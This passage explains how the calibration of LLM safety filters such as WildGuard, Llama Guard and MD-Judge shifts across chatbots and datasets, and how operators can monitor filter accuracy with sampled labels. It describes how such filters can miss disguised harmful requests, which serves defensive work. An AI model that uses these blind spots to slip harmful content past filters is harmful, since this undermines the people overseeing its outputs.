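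Replacing the chatbot can also change a filter's calibration. Liu and colleagues measured calibration separately for each chatbot's responses to disguised harmful requests. The filter WildGuard had an ECE of 9.2% on Qwen's responses and 37.3% on Koala's, although some of the difference may be due to chance because the groups were small.

They also fitted a temperature to each filter on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. This lowered Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts only slightly, from 28.5% to 26.3%. On responses, it raised the ECE of MD-Judge, the best calibrated filter, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

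Contextual calibration, another method, needs no labels. It measures the probabilities the filter gives an empty message, divides each real message's probabilities by them, and rescales the results to sum to one. WildGuard gives an empty message a 0.995 probability of being safe, so the correction lowers a 98% probability of "safe" to 20%. WildGuard's ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on a set of harmful prompts but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation. Contextual calibration helped most of the other filters on prompts, but it is unsafe to apply without checking it on labelled messages.

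### Monitoring with few labels

Unlabelled traffic can provide some warning that accuracy has fallen. If a filter is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so a falling average suggests that more answers are wrong. Another method that Moreo describes uses validation data to find the confidence level above which the share of predictions equals the filter's accuracy. The share of new predictions above that level is the estimate of its accuracy on new messages. Both methods can fail if the filter is just as confident about unfamiliar messages that it gets wrong.

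The operator has to label a random sample of the automated decisions as well as the messages sent to review. With a threshold of 0.70, the filter in the cost example never sends a message with a confidence of 0.80 to review, so the operator could not learn from reviews alone that only 60% of those answers are right.

Estimating ECE precisely takes thousands of labels, but checking one decision takes far fewer. If 60 of 100 sampled answers with a confidence of 0.80 are right, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 50 to 70%. This rules out 80% and justifies sending these messages to review. With 50 labels at the same observed accuracy, the interval would reach 74%, and the better choice would still be uncertain.

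The sample can include more messages from near the threshold, where a calibration error is most likely to change a decision. To estimate the filter's overall accuracy or calibration, the operator then has to weight each message by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the operator labels half of the messages near the threshold and one in 100 of the others, each labelled message counts as 2 in the first group and as 100 in the second.

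The operator should label some of the messages that the filter lets through. In the example with disguised requests, 500 passed messages would contain about one unsafe message before the change and about six after it. The operator would have a good chance of noticing this problem, which would look like an improvement in the estimate from flagged messages.
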